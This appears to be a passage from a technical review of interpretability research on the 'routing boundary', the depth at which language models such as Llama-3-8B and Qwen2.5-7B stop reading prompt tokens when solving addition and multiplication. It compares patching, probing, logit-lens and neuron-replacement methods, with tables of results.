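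Models didn't seem to use deeper layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by that layer's effect on later tokens. This average didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. Like the multiple-choice results, this suggests that difficulty alone may not move the boundary much. But the average could stay the same even if the last necessary block moved.

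Gromov and colleagues removed about half the layers of a model with little loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the model got worse at mathematics. Deleting a layer removes its MLP as well as its attention, and Llama-3-8B appears to do its adding in MLPs after the operands arrive. The loss in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that late attention is necessary.

### Larger, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

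*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. It finds that models underuse their depth regardless of size, training method or task. But it measures depth with the logit lens and the similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. Neither measure shows whether attention in late layers still brings in information needed for the answer.

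*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to study instruction conflicts, but compares positions instead of depths. It gives models a procedure to follow and a retrieved text that partly violates it, such as rules for vegan cooking and a classic tiramisu recipe. It copies states from a run with a compatible text into the conflicting run and measures the shift in log-probability towards valid answers.

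In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the state at one early step of the answer produced a shift of 4.96. Replacing the states across the whole retrieved text produced a shift of only 0.47, and replacing those across the procedure produced almost none. The other three models, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The large shift doesn't by itself imply an early boundary, because patching the current position late enough in the network must change the output.

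The difference between the two runs was usually largest three to four tokens into the answer, and it rarely peaked while the model was still processing the prompt. An experiment on longer answers that patches only the last token of the prompt would therefore stop before the conflict had its full effect.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the conflict had spread beyond the retrieved text, apparently to other tokens before the answer position read it. Llama-3-8B shifted by 0.63 when they removed the directions associated with the conflict from what attention read elsewhere in the input, compared with 0.11 for the retrieved text itself. A test that blocks only direct reading from the retrieved text would miss this route.

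### Depths side by side

To compare models with different numbers of blocks, researchers usually express depth as a share of all blocks. Csordás and colleagues provide some support for this scale. They trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This is evidence about what the states contain and doesn't show that routing also ends at the same relative depth.

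For addition, the estimates fall between 50% and 61% across three models. They vary much more across tasks, even between close relatives of Llama-3-8B. Some of this variation comes from the methods, because patching can place a boundary too early or too late. The figure in the negation row is the last block before the restriction that gave the highest accuracy, which is a different quantity from a boundary.

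| Model | Task | Method | Block | Share of all blocks | Comparable with the addition boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Two-number sums (Yan) | Patching and attention ablation | 17 of 32 | 53% | Reference |
| Llama-3-8B | Three-number sums (Mamidanna and colleagues) | Reduced model | 17 of 32 | 53% | Yes |
| Pythia-6.9B | Two-number sums (Mamidanna and colleagues) | Reduced model | 16 of 32 | 50% | Weakly: many answers lost |
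| GPT-J-6B | Two-number sums (Mamidanna and colleagues) | Reduced model | 17 of 28 | 61% | Weakly: many answers lost |
| Three models | Capitals (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | Attention removed | About 20–25 of 32 | 63–78% | Partly: no exact threshold |
| Llama2-7B | Answers from a paragraph (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | Attention removed | 27 of 32 | 84% | Partly: longer answers |
| Llama 2 7B | Translation (Dumas and colleagues) | Last-token patch | 17 or 18 of 32 | 53–56% | Partly: patching only |
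| Llama-3.1-8B | Weekdays (Feucht and colleagues) | Last-token patch | About 19 of 32 | 59% | Partly: patching only |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | False capitals (Minder and colleagues) | Last-token patch | 25–29 of 32 | 78–91% | Partly: patching only |
| Olmo 7B Instruct | Multiple choice, A–D (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Last-token patch | 24 or 25 of 32 | 75–78% | Partly: both prompts share the letters |
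| Olmo 7B Instruct | Multiple choice, unusual letters (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Last-token patch | 29 or 30 of 32 | 91–94% | Partly: patching only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One arithmetic example (Csordás and colleagues) | Erasing single tokens | About 16 of 32 | About 50% | No: single example, one token at a time |
| Llama 3.1 70B | School mathematics (Csordás and colleagues) | Skipping whole layers | About the middle | About 50% | No: late reading still possible |
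| Six base models | Negation (Zhou and colleagues) | Attention restricted | 16 of 32 to 22 of 28 | 50–79% | No: point of highest accuracy |

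## What the boundary shows and what it does not

The routing boundary supports the narrow claim that, when Llama-3-8B answers "Calculate: 347+76 = " with a single token, the last position's state after block 17 contains enough information for the remaining MLPs to produce 423 without further attention to other tokens.

Yan goes further, calling this depth the "result-writing boundary" and presenting the patching test as a way to locate the meaning of the answer. This description suggests that the state after block 17 already contains 423, but neither test checks whether it does. Fifteen MLPs still act on that state before the model outputs a token, and they could be doing the addition.

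### Two operands or one sum

Write $h(a,b)$ for the last position's state after a given block, when the prompt asks for $a+b$. Two very different kinds of state would pass both tests:

$$h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h(a,b) = r(a+b)$$

The first stores the operands separately and leaves the adding to later MLPs. The second stores only the finished sum.

A researcher can tell them apart by averaging the state over many problems with the same sum $s$:

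$$\bar h_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{a+b=s} h(a,b)$$

where $n_s$ is the number of such problems. For 642 there are 641, from 1+641 to 641+1. If the state stores the finished sum, every term equals $r(642)$ and so does the average. If it stores the operands separately, the average is the mean of $f$ over the numbers 1 to 641 plus the mean of $g$ over the same numbers. For 643, the means run from 1 to 642. One extra number normally changes a mean this large very little, so the later MLPs would have almost nothing to distinguish 642 from 643.

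There is an exception if the state stores each operand linearly, with $f(a)$ equal to $a$ times a fixed vector. Operands that sum to 642 average 321, so the averaged state would look like the state for 321+321, and sufficiently precise MLPs could still compute 642 from it. In earlier work cited in *Modular Arithmetic*, classifiers recovered a number's individual digits from the residual stream but not its exact value, which makes this less likely. An output near 642 would therefore be weak evidence that the state holds the sum, and an output of exactly 642 would be much better evidence.

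To run the test on Llama-3-8B, a researcher would copy the averaged state $\bar h_{642}$ into the last position of a run on 347+76, once for each depth. An ordinary last-token patch transfers 642 from block 17 onward. If the averaged state transferred it only from block 20, for example, the sum would seem to become available three blocks after the operands arrive. Yan's range has 800 possible sums, so testing each on one target prompt after blocks 17 to 32 would take 12,800 short runs, plus the runs to compute the averages.

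Averaging also shortens the vector, because the parts that differ between problems cancel. A failure might come from this shortening, so it makes sense to repeat the test with the average rescaled to the usual length.

### An informal test on multiplication

In 2026, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in reply to a forum post on how Qwen2.5-7B multiplies. The researcher didn't name the model but referred to the same layers as the post, so it was presumably also Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks. Because Qwen writes 168 digit by digit, the relevant states are at the equals sign, the 1 and the 6.

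The researcher saved the states at these positions for a large set of prompts such as "For example, 7x24=168", then patched in one of the following:

- the average over all problems with a given digit in a given place of the answer
- the average over all problems with exactly the desired answer
- the state from a single problem with that answer

With all three, the probability of the patched-in answer was very low at layer 20. It rose over layers 22 to 24, at depths that varied slightly with the digit and the method, and had levelled off by layer 24.

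The success of the averages suggests that by layer 24 these positions hold information about the answer that doesn't depend on the operands. The averages for single digits are better evidence than those for exact products, because averaging over problems with the same product doesn't always cancel the operands. If the factors go up to 99, there are 14 ways to write 168 as an ordered product but only two ways to write 679, as 7×97 and 97×7, so the average for 679 still contains a lot of information about 7 and 97.

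All three patches started to work within about two layers of each other. The patch from a single problem includes any operand information that has arrived, so it should have started to work many layers before the averages if Qwen had received the operands many layers before multiplying them. Either Qwen has the answer very soon after the operands arrive, or attention kept reading the target's operands until about layer 22 and overrode all three patches.

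Switching off attention after the patched layer would help decide between these explanations. This gives no new information with an ordinary patch, but patching in an average gives $G_{k+1}(\bar h_s)$, which no run on a single prompt provides. If patching in the average worked at layer 20 with later attention off, the answer was already there and later attention had been obscuring it.

This shows that the averaging test is practical and can give a clear result. It doesn't show when Llama-3-8B computes the sum, because Llama-3-8B is a different model, performs a different operation and writes the whole answer as one token.

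### Changing one digit of the answer

Yan tested the state after the boundary more directly by trying to change a single digit of the sum. For 347+76, the goal might be to turn 423 into 453. The first step is to find a direction for each possible tens digit $v$, using only sums with the same hundreds digit:

$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{hundreds } 4,\ \text{tens } v] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{hundreds } 4,\ \text{tens not } v]$$

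Here $h$ is the last position's state at the chosen layer. Dividing $u_v$ by its length gives $\hat u_v$. The edit then removes some of the direction for 2 and adds some of the direction for 5:

$$h' = h - \beta\,\hat u_2 + \alpha\,\hat u_5$$

The remaining blocks run as usual, and the edit succeeds only if the model outputs exactly 453. Yan generally uses a small set of problems to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each either half or all of the original length of the corresponding $u_v$, then keeps them fixed for the main test.

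These are modest changes. Write $\mu_v$ for the average state with tens digit $v$. If the ten digits are equally common, the full-strength edit adds

$$u_5 - u_2 = \tfrac{10}{9}(\mu_5 - \mu_2)$$

so it moves the state only slightly further than the distance between the average states for 2 and 5.

Directions learned for one hundreds digit don't necessarily work for another, so Yan compared several versions. Those for the tens digit used different hundreds digits, and those for the units digit used different combinations of the operands' tens digits.

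| Version | Direction used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Learned from sums with the same hundreds digit | Succeeds, and serves as the upper limit |
| Transferred | Learned with another hundreds digit and used unchanged | Success collapses |
| Rotated | Learned with another hundreds digit, then rotated to match | Recovers most of the direct version's success |
| Wrong rotation | Rotated to match a different hundreds digit | Doesn't recover |
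| Random rotation | Rotated at random | Doesn't recover |

The two failed controls show that an arbitrary rotation isn't enough. But the rotated version adds less evidence than it seems to, because Yan's formula chooses the rotation that best matches the two sets of directions across all digit values, including those in the edit. After rotation, the two sets have an average cosine similarity close to 1, so the rotated direction for 5 is nearly the same vector as the direct one, and we would expect it to work. A harder test would fit the rotation on eight digits and use it to edit between the other two.

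The direct edits are better evidence of whether the model has settled the answer. If later MLPs were still calculating the tens digit from 347 and 76, they would probably write a 2 again and undo the edit. If edits at a given layer consistently succeeded, that would suggest that the result's digits already control the output at that layer.

It would be useful to know at which layer such success begins, but Yan shows success by layer only as plotted curves and gives no percentages in the text. In the paper's other main comparison, which pools layers 24 to 26, transferred edits work less well as the change in the digit grows, while rotated edits still work about as well as direct ones. Yan suggests that bigger changes involve more carrying. This can't be right for an edit that replaces one digit of the result, since changing 423 to 493 leaves the other digits the same.

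Yan's measurements show that the state keeps changing well past the boundary. For the sum of the operands' units digits, directions learned with different tens digits have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 at layer 17, 0.81 at layer 20 and 0.41 at layer 28. At layer 17, a transferred direction is almost the same as a direct one, so edits using either should succeed or fail together. If both fail there and direct edits start to work a few layers later, the model probably hadn't finished adding when routing ended.

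### What the later MLPs contribute

Experiments on individual MLP neurons also suggest that much of the adding happens after the operands arrive. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B whose activity depends on one digit place, such as the units (7+1) in 347+231. It then replaced those neurons' activity at the last position with their activity on a second problem. For example, if the first problem is 347+231=578 and the second is 261+512=773, replacing only the units neurons should give 573, with the first problem's hundreds and tens digits and the second problem's units digit.

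In 200 pairs of additions, the output changed to exactly the intended number in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The replacement covered layers 15 to 24 in the paper's numbering, and extending it to layer 28 made no significant difference. The set of neurons for a digit place included, on average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer, so these edits are large and imprecise. They still show that MLPs in this range help determine separate digits of the sum.

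The MLPs don't seem to handle carrying in the same way. When the activity of the units neurons came from a problem that carries, the probability of the result without the carry rose most. For example, replacing the units activity of 347+231 with that of 347+415, where the units digits add up to 12, raised the probability of 572 more than that of 582. The paper concludes that the model uses a separate mechanism to work out carries.

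The same study found that the second operand arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. These match the two layers that Mamidanna and colleagues identified, so they are probably blocks 16 and 17. This is further evidence that operands arrive in two steps, this time for two-number sums, and it is hard to reconcile with the single step in Yan's patching results. Since the neuron replacements begin in these blocks, they can't show how much of the adding happens before the boundary.

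The clearest evidence on whether the state at the boundary holds the operands or their sum comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues could still replace one operand at a time just before the MLP in block 19, and could replace the sum just after it. If Llama-3-8B works the same way, its state at the boundary mainly holds operands, and most of the sum appears about two blocks later.

A simple additional test would be to zero the MLP outputs at the last position from block $m$ to the end and find the earliest $m$ at which the model still answers correctly. Success would show that none of the zeroed MLPs is necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret. With late attention also off, the test is identical to applying the logit lens after block $m-1$, so it could fail even if the sum is already there in a form that only the later MLPs can convert into an output.

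Switching off short ranges as well, such as the MLPs in blocks 18 to 20, while leaving the later ones on would therefore help. If the model still answered correctly, those three MLPs would not be essential for the addition. If it failed with them off but not with the MLPs in blocks 21 to 23 off, the earlier range would be a better candidate for where the addition happens. Replacing the outputs with averages over all sums would disrupt the model less than replacing them with zeros. A wrong answer such as 413 or 473 would suggest that the model had lost only the tens digit.

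### Why other methods give other layers

Researchers have used several methods to locate where Llama-3 models finalise their answers. The results differ largely because each method requires the model's internal state to meet a different condition.

| Method | What the state must contain | Depth for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and attention ablation (Yan) | Anything from which later MLPs can get the sum | After block 17 |
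| Trained classifier (Nikankin and colleagues) | Anything from which a linear formula can get the sum | From block 17 |
| Replacing a learned part of the state (Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B) | A small part that controls the sum | After the MLP in block 19 |
| Logit lens, sum in the top three (Mamidanna and colleagues) | The sum in nearly the output layer's format | Around block 25 |
| Logit lens, sum in first place (Yan, instruction-tuned model) | The sum in that format, ahead of every other token | Layers 23 to 31, by the paper's numbering |

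The layer number in the second row has to be converted. Nikankin and colleagues report success from layer 16 onward and select 200 neurons per layer, 3,200 in total. That makes 16 layers, which implies that they count from 0 and that their layer 16 is block 17.

#### A classifier can do the adding

It might seem that a linear classifier is too simple to add, so that finding the sum with one proves the model has already computed it. But suppose the state stores the two operands as exact quantities. The classifier could give each possible answer $s$ the score

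$$2s(a+b) - s^2 = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-s)^2$$

The left side is linear in $a$ and $b$, as a linear classifier requires, and the right side is largest when $s = a+b$. For 347 and 76, the score is 178,929 for 423 and 178,928 for both 422 and 424. The classifier picks the correct sum even though the state contains only the operands. The margin is so small that this formula needs extremely precise quantities, so it probably doesn't explain the high accuracy in practice. Still, it shows that a linear classifier's success doesn't prove that the model has done the addition.

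The choice of answers also matters. In the earlier study of the instruction-tuned model, Yan trained classifiers to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. Accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19, about where classifiers could detect carries. Classifiers for the individual digits of the sum levelled off at high accuracy only after about layer 28.

Yan interprets the difference between layers 19 and 28 as the model first forming the sum and later representing its digits, but it may come from the two classification tasks. Distinguishing 500 from 509 requires only the units digit, because the hundreds and tens are fixed. The digit classifiers had to recognise a 3 in the units whatever the other digits were. In Yan's 2026 paper, the direction for a digit depends increasingly on the other digits in deeper layers, which would make it harder to train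 a single classifier that works for all of them.

#### The answer can be readable but unused

A classifier can also find a quantity that plays no part in producing the answer. Darade and Thorat show this in their small transformers for finding a digit in another base, where the correct answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

for number $N$, base $B$ and digit position $D$. For 255 in base 16 and position 1, the quotient $N/B^D$ is about 15.94.

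Linear probes give only limited support to the natural guess that the model calculates this quotient at the token for the digit position and then sends it to the answer. The probes predicted the quotient from that token's state with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while a linear formula using $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly reached only 0.50. But the quotient was already substantially decodable from the same networks before training, when they couldn't do the task.

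Darade and Thorat then replaced everything the answer positions read from that token, in all ten blocks, with what those positions would have read in a second prompt. They used three kinds of second prompt, all with a different correct answer from the original prompt.

| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number | 100% | 0% |
| Only the base | 100% | 0% |
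| Only the digit position | 0% | 99.84% |

If the answer positions had read the quotient, changing the number would have changed the output. Replacing 255 with 100, for instance, makes the quotient in base 16 6.25, so the answer should have become 6. The model evidently reads only the digit position from that token, although a probe can find the quotient there. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the model never calculates the quotient, because the answer positions could still calculate it.

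For addition, someone could make the same kind of mistake by finding 423 at the equals sign with a classifier and concluding that the last position reads it from there. The non-last patch wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it replaces the operands along with anything stored at the equals sign.

#### The logit lens is often late

The logit lens has the opposite problem, because it detects a quantity only in the format of the output layer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* gives an example in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. For additions with larger numbers, the correct sum emerged in the logit lens around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the final layer. Replacing attention outputs at the last position suggested that layers 12 to 19 bring in the information from the prompt.

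The gap is even larger for the plus sign, which the lens detects 23 layers after it first affects the answer. With the lens, the token "+" reached a very high probability after attention in layer 37 in nearly all queries. But replacing layer 14's attention output with its output for the corresponding subtraction already lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

The lens showed the answers to small additions at earlier layers. The correct sum appeared from layer 26 and usually ranked first by layers 32 to 34. The paper suggests that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. The model may also compute both at the same depth but convert the small sums into output format sooner. The lens alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

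#### Reading a state with another language model

A more powerful tool can find the answer earlier, partly because it can compute part of the answer itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The forum post on multiplication used a published tool of this kind for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

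The descriptions often contained a different multiplication whose stated result had the right digit in the right place. This digit matched Qwen's output in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% for shuffled descriptions. A linear classifier at the same layer was right only 50.8% of the time. Changing the digit in a description and putting the reconstructed state back into Qwen changed the output to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases.

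The describing model could have finished the multiplication itself. When Qwen got a digit wrong, the description contained the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and the correct digit in only one, which is some evidence against this. But the describing model started as a copy of Qwen, so it may make the same mistakes. Whatever the description is based on, the patching results at layer 20 suggest that Qwen's later layers don't yet use it as a finished answer.

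### What the boundary is useful for

Within the tested task, the boundary is a good guide to where to edit. After block 17, replacing the states at all positions except the last has almost no effect on the answer, so an edit has to be made at the last position. But block 17 may not be the best place to change a digit of the result, because the state there may not contain the digits yet. Edits to the operands probably work best near the boundary, and edits to the sum a few blocks later.

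Even a change of wording requires a new check. Yan learned digit directions from prompts beginning "Calculate:" and tried them on three paraphrases. Two gave success rates close to the original, but the third gave a much lower one, and Yan doesn't investigate why.

The boundary can also help decide where to monitor the model. For these sums, the last position's state after block 17 determines the answer almost completely, so a monitor needs to read only that state. It doesn't matter if the monitor's classifier does some of the adding itself, because it only has to predict the output correctly. Information that a monitor finds at other positions after block 17 may no longer affect the answer.

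The boundary does not show that late attention can be pruned in general. Llama-3-8B can do these additions without the attention in 15 of its 32 blocks, but this result covers only one answer token on sums the model already gets right, and the boundary varies widely between tasks. A system that removed this attention only for addition would first have to recognise addition prompts reliably. Removing it for all prompts would require tests on the full range of text the model has to handle, including long answers.

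The boundary also can't show when a model reached a decision within a long written chain of reasoning. It is a depth in the computation of one token, while a chain may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own pass through all the blocks. The model might reach a conclusion early in the chain, store information about it at those tokens and attend to them much later. It might also write down an intermediate result and then use that text as input.

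In a short example of such planning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the description of its state already mentioned rabbits. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited versions back into states, and added the difference to the model's state there. The ending changed in about half of the attempts, with "mouse" and "house" now the most common.

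A boundary test on the final word would find the block by which the information needed to write "rabbit" reaches the position just before it. That could be a late block even though the model had chosen the rhyme a line earlier. To find when the model chose it, a researcher would have to intervene at each earlier token and find the first one where changing the plan changes the ending. A failed edit at one token wouldn't rule out a plan there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some of their edits may have failed because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered most at a different layer.
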